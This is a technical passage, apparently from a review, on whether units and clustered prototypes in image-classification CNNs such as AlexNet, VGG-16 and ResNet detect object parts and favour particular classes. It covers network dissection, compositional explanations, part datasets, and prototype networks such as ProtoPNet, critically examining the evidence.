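The published correlations are rounded, so the true value could be anywhere from about 0 to 0.2. Blacking out a torso removes most of the animal, and the regression makes torsos easy to detect. Part size could therefore explain most of the apparent link between discriminative parts and detected parts. Small, discriminative parts with high scores, such as bicycle wheels, are better evidence for the link than the overall correlation.

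### Depth, architecture and training task

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues repeated the detection test on several networks. The table gives the mean average precision over the 105 parts for the best groups of units. For VGG-16, the columns show results for the last layer in each of its last three blocks.

| Network and training | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ImageNet, then PASCAL detection | 19.1% | 21.1% | 24.2% |
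| AlexNet, ImageNet only | 20.0% | 21.5% | 23.2% |
| AlexNet, Places scenes | 17.5% | 17.6% | 18.1% |
| AlexNet, PASCAL detection only | 14.5% | 16.2% | 18.2% |
| VGG-16, ImageNet, then PASCAL detection | 12.9% | 21.5% | 26.1% |
| VGG-16, ImageNet only | 12.4% | 19.6% | 22.1% |

Scores rise with depth in every network, though barely in the one trained on scenes. In the first AlexNet in the table, conv1 scores 9.6%, which is a rough baseline for units that respond only to edges and colours.

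The training task affects part detection more than the architecture does. Training on ImageNet's whole-image labels produces nearly as much part detection as training on object boxes, so the units do not need to learn where objects are to detect parts. Training on scenes produces much less. Training on PASCAL alone also does poorly, probably because the dataset is too small for a network of this size.

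A deeper network does not necessarily detect semantic parts better. When trained only on ImageNet, VGG-16 scores slightly lower than AlexNet in the last layer. It scores higher only after fine-tuning, and even that comparison gives VGG-16 an advantage, because the genetic algorithm can choose from 512 units in its last layer but only 256 in AlexNet's.

### Network dissection

The detection test requires a separate regression for every unit and part. Network dissection, which Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Network Dissection*, needs no training and works on whole photographs. It is the method that identified the three bus detectors, and it uses the Broden dataset, whose labels include 234 parts. For each unit, the procedure is as follows:

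1. Record the response at every position in every image, and find the threshold that only 0.5% of these responses exceed.
2. Enlarge each feature map to the size of the labels by bilinear interpolation, which fills the gaps between neighbouring positions with weighted averages.
3. Mark every pixel where the enlarged map exceeds the threshold. Call this set of pixels M.
4. For each label, with pixels L, compute the intersection over union across the dataset: IoU = Σ |M ∩ L| / Σ |M ∪ L|. The sums leave out images that have no labels of the same category, such as parts.
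5. Assign the unit the label with the highest IoU, and count the unit as a detector if this exceeds 0.04.

A threshold of 0.04 is low. If the part and the unit's marks cover equal areas, the unit passes when only 8% of its marked area is on the part. For some parts, however, no unit can reach the threshold. The marks cover about 0.5% of all pixels, so even a unit that follows a label perfectly will fail if the label covers less than about 0.02% of the pixels or more than about 12.5%. The lower limit excludes parts that are very small or rare in the dataset, so dissection, like the detection test, favours larger parts.

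Bau and colleagues checked the labels with human raters. They took conv5 units in an AlexNet trained on Places for which people had already agreed on a description, and showed raters 15 of each unit's strongest images. The raters accepted 71% of the labels from dissection and 91% of the labels people had written. In conv1, the figures were 37% and 82%, mainly because Broden has few names for simple patterns.

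ResNet matched the largest number of different labels in its last convolutional layer, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Networks trained on Places matched more labels than networks trained on ImageNet. This is compatible with the finding that training on scenes leads to fewer part detectors, because dissection also counts whole objects. A network that classifies scenes can use beds and trees as clues without distinguishing their parts.

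Bau and colleagues also tested AlexNets trained without human labels on tasks such as solving image puzzles or restoring colour to photographs. These networks had many texture detectors but few object detectors. In an AlexNet trained on Places, object and part detectors both began to appear after about 10,000 training steps. Units did not start as texture detectors and then become part detectors. In a version without the fully connected layers, tripling the width of conv5 produced more matches, but widening it further to 1,024 or 2,048 units added few new labels. The number of matches also falls when a random rotation mixes the units, which is relevant to whether single units are special.

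### Parts and objects in VGG-16

For their 2020 study of the VGG-16 with the airplane unit, Bau and colleagues changed the procedure in two ways. They marked the top 1% of responses instead of the top 0.5%, and they replaced the human labels with the output of a segmentation model, a network that assigns a label to each pixel. The number of different labels that at least one unit matched was as follows:

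| Category | conv5_1 | conv5_3 |
|---|---|---|
| Object classes | 28 | 51 |
| Parts | 25 | 22 |
| Materials | 9 | 12 |
| Colours | 8 | 8 |

The number of object classes nearly doubles from conv5_1 to conv5_3, the last convolutional layer, where it is highest. The number of parts is highest in conv5_1, but it is only three lower in conv5_3, a difference that could easily be chance. The table therefore only partly supports the idea that the network first detects parts and then assembles them into objects.

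Bau and colleagues also use the word "part" unusually broadly. Besides the parts that the segmentation model can label, they count the top, bottom, left and right halves of the object's box as parts for each object class. With 335 object classes, these halves make up 1,340 of the 1,452 parts, so only about 112 are semantic parts in the usual sense. Some of the 25 parts in conv5_1 may be halves, such as the top half of a bed.

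The segmentation model is another source of error. Its mean intersection over union with human labels was 28.8% for parts and 23.4% for objects. A unit could follow a part closely and still score badly because the model marked the part in the wrong place.

### Formulas instead of single labels

Dissection gives each unit one label, even if the unit responds to several things. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, replaced the label with a logical formula, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". They built the formulas from 1,105 labels for scenes, objects, parts and colours, and studied the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on Places.

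A beam search builds the formula, starting with the single labels that overlap most with the unit's marked pixels. It then extends each label with every other label, using AND, OR or NOT, and keeps the ten best formulas for the next round. When formulas are limited to one label, the method is the same as dissection, and the mean intersection over union is 0.059. The mean rises to 0.099 when formulas can have up to ten labels.

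Some of this rise is inevitable, because longer formulas give the search more ways to fit the same pixels. The benefit is clearer in individual units. Dissection labels unit 106 "bullring", with a score of 0.05. The unit's length-ten formula scores 0.17 and includes pitches, baseball fields, tennis courts and volleyball courts, but excludes football fields. The unit evidently responds to sports grounds in general, and "bullring" was only the best single label.

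Mu and Andreas inspected 128 units and their formulas by hand. They judged 31% of the units polysemantic, because at least some of the things in the formula were unrelated. The other 69%, or 88 units, had a coherent meaning:

- For 50 units, the labels in the formula are related in meaning, such as different kinds of tower.
- For 28 units, the labels seem unrelated but the image regions look alike.
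- For 10 units, the formula narrows a label down, as with water that is not blue.

The 28 units show how a limited vocabulary can mislead. One of them has the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", and the images show that it responds to vertical rails, which all three objects have. People can name rails, but Broden has no label for them. A researcher who saw only the labels would think the objects were unrelated and call the unit polysemantic, when it may be a good detector of a part that several objects share.

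The exact wording of a formula deserves little weight, because very different formulas can fit a unit almost equally well. Beam search can discard the beginning of the best formula in an early round. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, developed a search that always finds the best formula of up to three labels. When they compared it with beam search on Broden, the two methods found different formulas for 9% of units in a ResNet-18, 23% in AlexNet and 39% in DenseNet-161. The better formulas usually contained different labels but scored only slightly higher. In the ResNet, the average score for the affected units rose from 0.073 to 0.077.

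The formulas also describe only a unit's strongest responses. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) divides the responses into ranges and finds a formula for each. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) replaces the formula with a weighted sum of concepts, which can predict how strongly a unit responds as well as whether it does.

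### Larger part vocabularies

Any of these tests can overlook a part detector if the part has no label, except the test where people chose their own names. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, address this by labeling images with a segmentation model that takes any list of words and marks the pixels that fit each one. A researcher who suspects that a unit responds to rails can add "rail" to the list and run the test again.

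Formulas built from these automatic labels fitted the strongest responses of the 512 units in a ResNet-18 trained on Places about as well as formulas built from human labels. The mean intersection over union was 0.079 for automatic labels and 0.070 for human labels. But a good fit to automatic labels shows only that a unit's responses overlap with the regions the segmentation model labelled, and the model may be wrong about where a part is.

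*PartImageNet++ Dataset* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared human part labels with the output of VLPart, a segmentation model that takes part names as text input. In the paper's examples, VLPart gave roughly sensible results for parts it had been trained on but failed on the parts of unfamiliar objects. Human labels are therefore still necessary for testing whether a unit detects a part.

PartImageNet++ provides such labels for all 1,000 ImageNet classes, with 100 training images per class. It covers far more objects than the earlier datasets:

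| Dataset | Object classes | Part classes | Images | Part classes per object class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL-Part | 20 | 193 | 19,000 | 9.7 |
| PACO | 75 | 456 | 76,700 | 6.1 |
| PartImageNet | 158 | 609 | 24,000 | 3.9 |
| PartImageNet++ | 1,000 | 3,308 | 100,000 | 3.3 |

The last column shows that PartImageNet++ has wider coverage but less detailed part labels. Most four-legged animals are labelled with only a head, a body, feet and a tail, so a unit that responds to ears or muzzles would at best get partial credit for "head". Where two parts overlap heavily, the annotators usually labelled only the larger one, so an acoustic guitar has a fingerboard but no strings. Some objects that are hard to divide, such as flatworms, have a single "part" covering the whole animal. PASCAL-Part remains the better test for small parts in the few classes it covers.

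Li and colleagues used the new labels to train networks for part segmentation, object segmentation, learning from few examples and more robust recognition. They did not count which units of existing classifiers detect parts, so their results do not update the figures for AlexNet and VGG-16.

In one experiment, a ResNet-50 was trained to resist deliberately altered images, with small extra layers that had to predict object parts from its intermediate features. Accuracy rose from 67.1% to 67.8% on normal images and from 38.1% to 39.1% on one type of altered image. These gains suggest that part information helps a little, but they don't suggest that single units carry it, because the extra layers could combine many units to predict each part.

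A researcher could use PartImageNet++ to calculate a perfect wheel detector's expected share for each ImageNet class and compare it with the distributions of real units. Its part classes are specific to each object, so the researcher would first have to merge the separate wheel labels into one. Its 100 images per class come from ImageNet's training set, and the validation images have no part labels, so a network trained on ImageNet would be tested on its own training images.

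## Patch prototypes found by clustering features

Most tests for part detectors evaluate one unit at a time. But a layer produces a list of numbers at each position, 512 in VGG-16's pool4, and patches that look alike tend to produce similar lists. Clustering these lists therefore groups similar patches, and the centre of each cluster is a patch prototype. As with a unit, we can ask whether a prototype detects a part and whether it favours one class.

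### From feature vectors to prototypes

The list of numbers at one position is a feature vector. A crop of 224 by 224 pixels gives pool4 14 × 14 = 196 positions, and therefore 196 feature vectors. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Visual Concepts and Compositional Voting*, give a detailed account of how to group them:

1. Run a set of images through the network and take 100 random feature vectors from each. From here on, ignore which image and which position a vector came from.
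2. Divide each vector by its length, so that every vector has length 1.
3. Choose K starting centres among the vectors.
4. Assign each vector to its nearest centre, then move each centre to the mean of its vectors. Repeat until the assignments settle. This is the k-means algorithm.
5. As an option, merge groups that are wide compared with the distance between their centres.

A new patch belongs to the prototype whose centre is nearest to its feature vector f. If the centre μ also has length 1, the squared distance is

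‖f − μ‖² = 2 × (1 − f · μ)

where f · μ is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The nearest prototype is then the one with the highest cosine. Take a layer with only three channels and a patch that produces the responses 3, 4 and 0. The vector's length is 5, so step 2 turns it into (0.6, 0.8, 0). Its cosine is 0.96 with a prototype at (0.8, 0.6, 0), 0.6 with one at (1, 0, 0) and 0 with one at (0, 0, 1), and the patch goes to the first.

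Step 2 discards the strength of the response, so a patch that barely activates the layer, such as plain sky, counts as much as a wheel. The step was still critical for detecting parts, which suggests that the pattern across channels carries more visual information than the overall strength of the response.

### Visual concepts in vehicles

*Unsupervised learning of object semantic parts from internal states of CNNs* introduced these prototypes in 2015 as "visual concepts". The hypothesis was that a network represents object parts by the joint activity of many filters, not by single ones. The network was a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet, and the images showed cars, airplanes, bicycles, motorbikes, buses and trains, each cropped to the object. The researchers clustered the pool4 features of each vehicle class separately and, after merging, had between 176 prototypes (for cars) and 257 (for motorbikes).

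They describe about 70% of the pool4 concepts as visually tight, meaning the patches nearest the centre look much alike, compared with about 30% of the single filters. These are rough figures from their own inspection. As a more objective check, they averaged the 500 best patches for several concepts and several filters, and the concepts gave sharper averages.

Some of this difference follows from the method. A patch must match a prototype across all 512 channels to be near it, but it can rank high for a filter with a large value in one channel, regardless of the other 511. Any grouping by whole vectors should therefore look tighter than a ranking by one channel, whether or not the network represents the groups as parts.

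The concepts also cover most of the object. Nearly every region of a rendered car matched one. K-means makes this likely too, since it assigns every sampled vector to a centre, including vectors from plain bodywork and the background.

Concepts from higher layers correspond to larger pieces of the object. However, whole pool5 patches looked less tight than pool4 patches because pool5's effective receptive field is small.

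### Prototypes against single filters

Detection tests are harder to pass by construction. The first used PASCAL3D+, a dataset of rigid objects with marked keypoints, such as a car's wheels and headlights. A prototype fires wherever the feature vector is within a threshold distance of the prototype's centre. A detection is correct if it lies within 56 pixels of the keypoint, a fairly lenient margin equal to a quarter of the crop's shorter side. Varying the firing threshold gives an average precision. For each keypoint, the researchers took the best prototype and the best filter. They also trained a linear classifier on labelled keypoints to see how well a supervised method could do with the same features.

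| Vehicle | Best single filter | Best prototype, after merging | Supervised classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| Bicycle | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Motorbike | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| Bus | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.68 |
| Train | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| Airplane | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.53 |

The prototypes outperform the filters in every class, even though each keypoint had 512 candidate filters and only about 200 candidate prototypes. However, the prototypes came from images of the same class they were tested on, while the filters were learned for all of ImageNet.

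The advantage of prototypes depends on the number of clusters. For cars, 512 clusters without merging scored 0.48, while 64 clusters scored 0.40, hardly more than the best filters. The advantage also varies by keypoint. A single filter already found car wheels with an average precision of 0.86, and a prototype raised this only to 0.92. For the nose of an airplane, the best filter did better than the best merged prototype, scoring 0.41 against 0.21.

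Pool5 did about as well as pool4 for cars, with a mean of 0.47. It was better for windshields and worse for wheels, and the researchers conclude that pool5 suits large parts and pool4 small ones. Headlights do not fit this conclusion, since they are small but scored higher with pool5 (0.55) than with pool4 (0.41). A pool5 patch may detect a headlight partly from the front of the car around it.

About ten keypoints are too few to account for two hundred prototypes, so the researchers also labelled parts densely over the whole vehicle, using 35 parts for cars and 17 for airplanes. The best prototypes again scored higher than the best filters, with 0.53 against 0.36 for cars, 0.37 against 0.28 for airplanes and 0.83 against 0.75 for bicycles.

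These labels are closer to patches than to the parts in PASCAL-Part. One car "part" is the side mirror together with the side window and windshield. Another is an oblique line running down the windshield from top left to bottom right. Each label stands for one visual pattern, about as large as a pool4 receptive field and often tied to a viewpoint. A pool4 prototype is much more likely to match such a label than to match "door" or "mirror". The results are good evidence that clusters correspond to repeatable pieces of a vehicle, but weaker evidence that they correspond to the parts people name.

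### Prototypes that match several parts

A prototype can score badly as a detector of any one part because it responds to several parts that look alike. One car prototype responds to both side windows and front windows, so scoring it as a side-window detector counts its responses to front windows as false alarms. Another responds to the strip where the car meets the ground, both at the side and under the front bumper.

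*Unsupervised learning of object semantic parts from internal states of CNNs* therefore scored each prototype against its best-matching set of two, three or four parts, with a penalty for missing any of them. Scores rose considerably, and most prototypes did best with between one and three parts. Scores would have risen somewhat anyway, because 35 parts give 59,500 sets of two to four, and the best of these will score well partly by luck. A larger set also contains more correct answers, so even random responses have a higher precision. The visual resemblance between the matched parts is better evidence for the result than the higher scores.

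Some prototypes scored badly even with this freedom, particularly for airplanes and trains. Many of these responded to background, such as sky around the airplanes and railway tracks or trees around the trains. A few had no obvious meaning.

Conversely, one part often has several prototypes, each for a different region of it. Many prototypes are also specific to a viewpoint. When the researchers split the car images into five viewpoints and took the best viewpoint for each keypoint, the mean average precision rose from 0.45 to 0.67 for prototypes and from 0.38 to 0.58 for filters. Picking the best of five inflates both figures, but a detector that worked equally well from every viewpoint would gain much less.

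These tests did not measure class selectivity. Every image in a test came from the class that supplied the prototypes, so the results don't show how often a car-wheel prototype responds to a bus. Wang and colleagues say they drew their negative examples from the same object partly because parts of different vehicles are easy to confuse. If so, some of their prototypes would probably respond to several classes.

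### Dictionaries that record where each prototype occurs

Measuring selectivity requires a single set of prototypes and a record of how often each occurs in every class. A later line of work on recognizing objects partly hidden behind other things produced both.

In *Combining Compositional Models and Deep Networks For Robust Object Classification under Occlusion*, Kortylewski, Liu and colleagues (2019) clustered pool4 vectors from a VGG-16 into a dictionary of prototypes. They marked a prototype as active at a position if its cosine with the feature vector there exceeded 0.45. Pool4 responses are never negative, so the cosines range from 0 to 1 and 0.45 is a moderate threshold. At this threshold, every position had at least one active prototype but no more than a few. In the three-channel example, the two prototypes with cosines of 0.96 and 0.6 would both be active for the same patch.

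For each class y, they then estimated α(p, k, y), the probability that prototype k is active at position p. The model scores an image for a class by multiplying, over all positions and prototypes, α where the prototype is active and 1 − α where it is not. The score for cars therefore rises when wheels appear low in the picture and falls when they appear in the sky. Each class has four maps of α, roughly one per viewpoint, because a car's wheels appear in different places from the front than from the side.

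This classifier, with an added component that lets it ignore hidden positions, identified 92.1% of fully visible vehicles, compared with 98.6% for VGG-16. When other objects covered 60–80% of the vehicle, it identified 87.1%, compared with 42.7% for VGG-16. So the prototypes and their positions preserve most of the information about vehicle class in pool4.

Kortylewski, He and colleagues (2020), in *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks*, removed the yes-or-no threshold. They treat each prototype as a von Mises–Fisher distribution, which is roughly a bell curve for vectors of length 1:

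p(f | k) = exp(σ × μₖ · f) / Z(σ)

Here μₖ is the centre, σ sets how narrow the distribution is, and Z(σ) makes the probabilities add up to 1. With the paper's setting of σ = 30, a rise of 0.1 in the cosine makes the vector e³ ≈ 20 times as likely. The probability of a feature vector at position p in class y is Σₖ α(p, k, y) × p(f | k). The coefficients α at each position now sum to 1 over the prototypes.

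A convolutional filter one position wide can compute the product μₖ · f, so a network can include a prototype as an ordinary unit in an added layer. Kortylewski and colleagues call these units vMF kernels. A single unit then represents a pattern that was spread over 512 channels.

### Dissecting the kernels

In a longer paper also called *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks*, Kortylewski, Liu and colleagues (2020) tested whether the kernels detect parts. They applied network dissection, using only Broden's part labels, to VGG-16, ResNet-50 and ResNeXt (a variant of ResNet). In each network, they dissected the channels of a late layer (pool5 in VGG-16, the last stage in the other two), then the kernels obtained by clustering that layer's features on vehicle images, and finally the same kernels after fine-tuning to classify the vehicles. Fine-tuning changed the kernels and coefficients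 but not the network beneath them.

Some of the original channels matched parts unrelated to vehicles, such as "pot" and "cap". No kernels matched these parts, and more kernels than channels matched vehicle parts such as "door" and "stern". Fine-tuning removed more of the unrelated parts and reduced the number of kernels per vehicle part. The results appear as bar charts, without totals.

The shift towards vehicle parts is expected when clustering vehicle patches, and it does not show that the network's own units are organised that way. The effect of fine-tuning is harder to interpret. Kortylewski and colleagues think the kernels became less redundant and more diverse, but a kernel would also drop out of the count if training had moved it from a nameable part to some other pattern that separates buses from trains. Training improved classification accuracy under occlusion, which is consistent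 with both explanations.

Restricting the labels to parts also removes a check that ordinary dissection provides. A kernel that responds to whole buses cannot match "bus", and will count as a part detector if it overlaps enough with "door".

Kortylewski and colleagues warn that Broden's part labels are coarse. "Windowpane", for example, covers the windows of cars, airplanes and houses, so the labels may not match what the kernels have learned. The test therefore cannot distinguish a kernel for car windows from one for windows in general, so it reveals little about class selectivity.

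### An occurrence distribution from the coefficients

The coefficients themselves hold that information, although Kortylewski and colleagues used them only to classify images and find hidden regions. In the 2019 model, α(p, k, y) is the probability that prototype k is active at position p. Summed over the positions, it gives the number of positions at which the prototype is active in an average image of class y:

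N(k, y) = Σₚ α(p, k, y)

The prototype's occurrence distribution is this number divided by its total over all classes c:

q(k, y) = N(k, y) / Σ꜀ N(k, c)

If a class has four maps, one first averages them, weighting each map by the share of the class's images that belong to that map. The average needs no correction for class frequency because every α is already a rate within one class.

Suppose there are three classes, and the feature map has only four positions. The table gives invented coefficients for two prototypes:

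| Prototype and class | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | Sum | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel, car | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 60% |
| Wheel, bus | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 36% |
| Wheel, airplane | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 4% |
| Sky, car | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 10% |
| Sky, bus | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 5% |
| Sky, airplane | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.7 | 85% |

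The wheel prototype has an entropy of 1.16 bits and the sky prototype 0.75, out of a possible 1.58. As with single units, the sky prototype is more class-selective even though the wheel prototype is the one that detects a part.

The sum discards position, which the model also uses. For example, a window prototype might be active at four positions in both the average car and the average bus, but always high up in the car and halfway up in the bus. Its shares for the two classes would be equal, even though its location would separate them perfectly.

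For the 2020 model, the same sum gives the number of positions that the model attributes to the prototype. The coefficients should come from before fine-tuning, because training for classification favours whatever separates the classes and may move a coefficient further from the prototype's real frequency. To limit this, Kortylewski and colleagues added two terms to the training objective that keep the kernels and coefficients close to the actual features, though the terms do not guarantee that the coefficients remain accurate frequencies. When they left both terms out of a ResNeXt version, training raised accuracy on fully visible vehicles from 98.1% to 99.5%, but lowered it from 67.9% to 58.3% on vehicles mostly covered by other objects. With both terms, accuracy on the mostly covered vehicles was 83.3%.

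### Clustering one class at a time

A low entropy would not show whether the selectivity came from the network or the clustering. Kortylewski and colleagues say they built their 2019 dictionary by clustering vectors from all the training images. But they also say they learned 50 components for each object class, which makes 600 for the 12 classes of PASCAL3D+. The second description suggests 12 separate clusterings, although 600 could also be the size of one joint dictionary.

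Clustering each class separately can make shared parts look class-specific. Suppose that car wheels and bus wheels differ slightly on average, by one standard deviation along some direction in feature space, and that both spread equally around their means. Separate clustering puts a centre at each mean. If each new wheel goes to the nearer centre, 69% of the patches at the "car wheel" prototype will come from cars and 31% from buses. Clustering the classes together with two centres would tend to divide the wheels along whatever direction they vary most, perhaps the viewing angle, so each prototype could be split about evenly between cars and buses.

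The rule for assigning patches affects the size of this artefact. Under nearest-centre assignment, each patch goes to only one prototype, and a small difference in distance decides which one. With the 0.45 threshold, a bus wheel can activate both wheel prototypes, so their distributions will be more alike. The 50 components per class are therefore a reason for caution about the 2019 dictionary, but do not show that its selectivity is an artefact.

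### Clustering all classes together

Clustering feature vectors from all classes together, without labels, rules out this explanation. If a prototype from this clustering still occurs mostly in one class, the features of that class must lie apart from the rest. Each class should supply the same number of images, since k-means will otherwise assign more centres to the common classes. The counts of each prototype per class should come from images not used in the clustering.

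In *Few-shot Learning by Exploiting Visual Concepts within CNNs*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2017) clustered features in this way to recognise new classes from one to five example images each. They trained a VGG-16 on 956 ImageNet classes, leaving out everything related to the 12 classes of PASCAL3D+, and then clustered pool4 vectors from all 12 classes together. They found that many prototypes still fired mainly for one class or a few, which they call category sensitivity. Neither the training nor the clustering used labels for these 12 classes, so those labels cannot have produced the selectivity.

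The direct evidence is thin, however. Deng and colleagues plot the occurrence distributions of three prototypes over 6 of the 12 classes. Each distribution is high for one or two classes and low for the others. The paper gives no entropy, purity or other summary for the rest of the dictionary, so it is unclear how many prototypes "many" refers to, and the three shown may be among the clearest.

The small number of images is also a problem. Five images from each of 12 classes yield 60 × 196 = 11,760 feature vectors, an average of about 59 for each of the 200 prototypes, and neighbouring vectors in one photograph overlap heavily. A prototype could consist largely of patches from a single bus, and would then look selective for buses in any count that included that photograph.

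Their classification results are firmer but less direct evidence. With five examples per class and 200 prototypes, a simple model of which prototypes occur where reached 66.0% accuracy on the 12 classes, compared with 52.3% for matching the raw pool4 features and 8.3% for guessing. The prototypes clearly carry information about class, but the model combines all of them with their positions, so prototypes shared by many classes could also have done well.

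The 2020 version of the compositional model also seems to have clustered all classes together, since its published algorithm passes the vectors of every training image to one clustering step. One of its results suggests that classes share prototypes. On 100 ImageNet classes, a ResNeXt with 512 kernels correctly classified 92.9% of fully visible objects, and one with 1,024 kernels classified 94.2%. If each kernel served only one class, the smaller model would have had about five per class. Kortylewski and colleagues take the small difference in accuracy as a sign that classes share kernels efficiently. This is plausible, but even five kernels per class might be enough in the last stage of a ResNeXt.

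### Patterns mined for one class

In 2015, Li and colleagues published mid-level pattern mining, which uses class labels to choose which groups of patches to keep, rather than which patches to group, as clustering by class does. They describe each patch by the units that respond most strongly to it in a fully connected layer, and then search for combinations of units that predict a class. The search uses association rules, a technique from the analysis of shopping baskets, where a rule might be that people who buy bread and cheese also buy wine.

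A rule's support, the share of patches that contain the combination, must be high enough for the pattern to be common. Its confidence, the share of those patches that come from the target class, must be high enough for the pattern to be distinctive. If 40 of 1,000 patches contain a combination and 36 of those come from cars, the support is 4% and the confidence for cars is 90%.

Confidence is the same quantity as precision, so the search rejected every pattern that lacked low entropy. Low entropy among the mined patterns is therefore not a discovery about the network. The number of patterns that pass and how well they generalize to new images are more informative. *Unsupervised learning of object semantic parts from internal states of CNNs* makes a related criticism, that this work used the network only as a source of features and did not examine how its intermediate filters capture mid-level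 patterns. ProtoPNet (2019) builds in class specificity even earlier, by assigning each prototype to a class before training.

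## Prototypes and filters trained to stand for one class or part

ProtoPNet (prototypical part network) assigns each prototype to a class before training, then trains it to stand for a part of that class. In *This Looks Like That*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018; final version 2019) designed it so that its classifications can be explained the way a birdwatcher might explain them, for example by the resemblance between a bird's head and that of a clay-coloured sparrow. They tested it mainly on CUB, a dataset of 200 bird species.

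### How ProtoPNet classifies a bird

1. An ordinary convolutional network, such as a VGG-16 or a ResNet already trained on ImageNet, turns the photograph into a map of 7 by 7 positions. Two extra layers reduce the feature vector at each position to between 128 and 512 numbers.
2. Each class has ten prototypes, which makes 2,000 for the birds. A prototype is a vector of the same length as the feature vectors.
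3. For each prototype, the network computes the squared distance d² to the feature vector at every position and converts it into a similarity, log[(d² + 1)/(d² + ε)]. The constant ε is small and keeps the score finite when the distance is zero. The 49 similarities form a map.
4. The network keeps only the largest value in each map.
5. The score for a class is a weighted sum of these 2,000 values.

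The similarity rises steeply as the distance approaches zero. With natural logarithms and a negligible ε, it is 0.7 at a squared distance of 1 and 4.6 at a squared distance of 0.01. In one example, a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow scores 3.95 for a prototype of that species' head and 1.45 for a prototype of the head of a Brewer's sparrow.

Training has three stages. In the first, the weight from each prototype to its own class stays at 1 and its weight to every other class stays at −0.5. The network adjusts everything else, including its convolutional layers, to minimise

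classification error + λ₁ × Clst + λ₂ × Sep

The cluster cost, Clst, is the smallest squared distance between any patch of a training image and any prototype of the image's class, averaged over the images. The separation cost, Sep, is the negative of the same average, calculated with the prototypes of all other classes. Minimising the sum therefore draws at least one patch of each sparrow image towards a sparrow prototype and pushes the patch closest to another species' prototype away from it.

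The second stage, projection, replaces each prototype with the nearest feature vector from a training image of the same class, so that every prototype corresponds to a real patch that can be shown to the user. The third stage adjusts the final weights, with a penalty that moves the −0.5 weights towards zero. This makes the network rely less on reasoning such as "it is not a warbler, so it is a sparrow".

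### Class selectivity by design

Chen and colleagues report that the patches nearest to a prototype generally show the same thing, such as heads of black-footed albatrosses, and mostly come from the prototype's own class. An occurrence distribution for such a prototype would have low entropy. But assigning prototypes to classes in advance, the separation cost, the negative weights and projecting each prototype onto a patch from its own class all favour this result.

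ProtoPNet can also prune its prototypes after training, automatically removing those whose nearest training patches come from mixed classes. This raises the average class purity of the rest, whatever the network has learned. Chen and colleagues justify the step by saying that the removed prototypes usually show background. Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues (2020), in *ProtoPShare*, examined the pruned prototypes and concluded that around 30% of them showed significant parts. Pruning by class counts therefore removes shared parts as well as background.

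The separation cost can also make a part shared by several classes look like several class-specific parts. In an example from Rymarczyk and colleagues, Henslow's sparrow and Lincoln's sparrow have separate prototypes for the eye, and training pushes the two apart however similar the eyes are. They also found eighteen prototypes, from seventeen species, that all showed a belly brighter than the wings. Each could be highly selective for its own species, whereas a single prototype that responded equally to all seventeen would have an entropy of 4.09 bits, out of a possible 7.64.

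ProtoPNet's class selectivity is therefore partly a design choice. It is weak evidence about ordinary networks, because training also changes the convolutional features that the prototypes are compared with. Selectivity that holds on new photographs is still a real result, since the loss terms apply only to the training images. It shows that a network can learn features that separate species patch by patch, though a network trained only to classify may have no such features.

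### Prototypes that classes can share

Rymarczyk and colleagues start from a trained ProtoPNet and merge prototypes across classes. They treat two prototypes p and q as similar if the two give similar scores to the same images:

similarity = 1 / Σ [g(x, p) − g(x, q)]²

Here g(x, p) is the highest similarity between prototype p and any patch of image x, and the sum runs over the training images. This finds pairs of prototypes that look alike to people but lie far apart in feature space, because the separation cost tends to push them apart. Each step merges a small percentage of the most similar pairs, adds up their weights, and briefly retrains the final layer.

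In a survey of 57 people, 195 of 285 answers rated the pairs chosen by this measure as more consistent than the pairs closest in feature space, and 61 favored the closest pairs. The effect of merging on accuracy is weaker evidence that the merged prototypes belong together, because merging random pairs also worked surprisingly well, even after half of the prototypes were gone. The network evidently had many more prototypes than it needed.

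The designer also sets the average amount of sharing by choosing the number of prototypes. If 2,000 prototypes with one class each are reduced to 400, each prototype has to serve about five classes on average. Only which classes share prototypes, and how unevenly, is learned from the images.

The same caution applies to ProtoPool, which *Interpretable Image Classification with Differentiable Prototypes Assignment* (2021) introduced. Each class has a fixed number of slots, and training gradually assigns a prototype from a shared pool to each slot, with a penalty for using the same prototype twice in one class. Each prototype is assigned to 2.73 classes on average. However, K classes with L slots each make K × L assignments, so N prototypes in use will average K × L / N classes regardless of the images. ProtoPool also keeps the cluster and separation losses, so training still pushes each prototype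 away from classes it isn't assigned to.

PIP-Net, from Nauta and colleagues, comes closer to letting selectivity emerge. It has no separate prototype vectors. Each channel of the last convolutional layer is a prototype, which makes it a unit in the usual sense, and the version that *MedicalPatchNet* (2025) tested on chest X-rays has 768 of them in a small ConvNeXt. At each position, a softmax turns the channels' responses into shares that add up to 1, so the channels compete. Responses of 2, 1 and 0, for example, become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network keeps each channel's largest share anywhere in the image, sₖ, and computes the score for class c as

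S(c) = Σₖ w(c, k) × sₖ, with every w(c, k) ≥ 0

A prototype can therefore add evidence for a class but never count against one.

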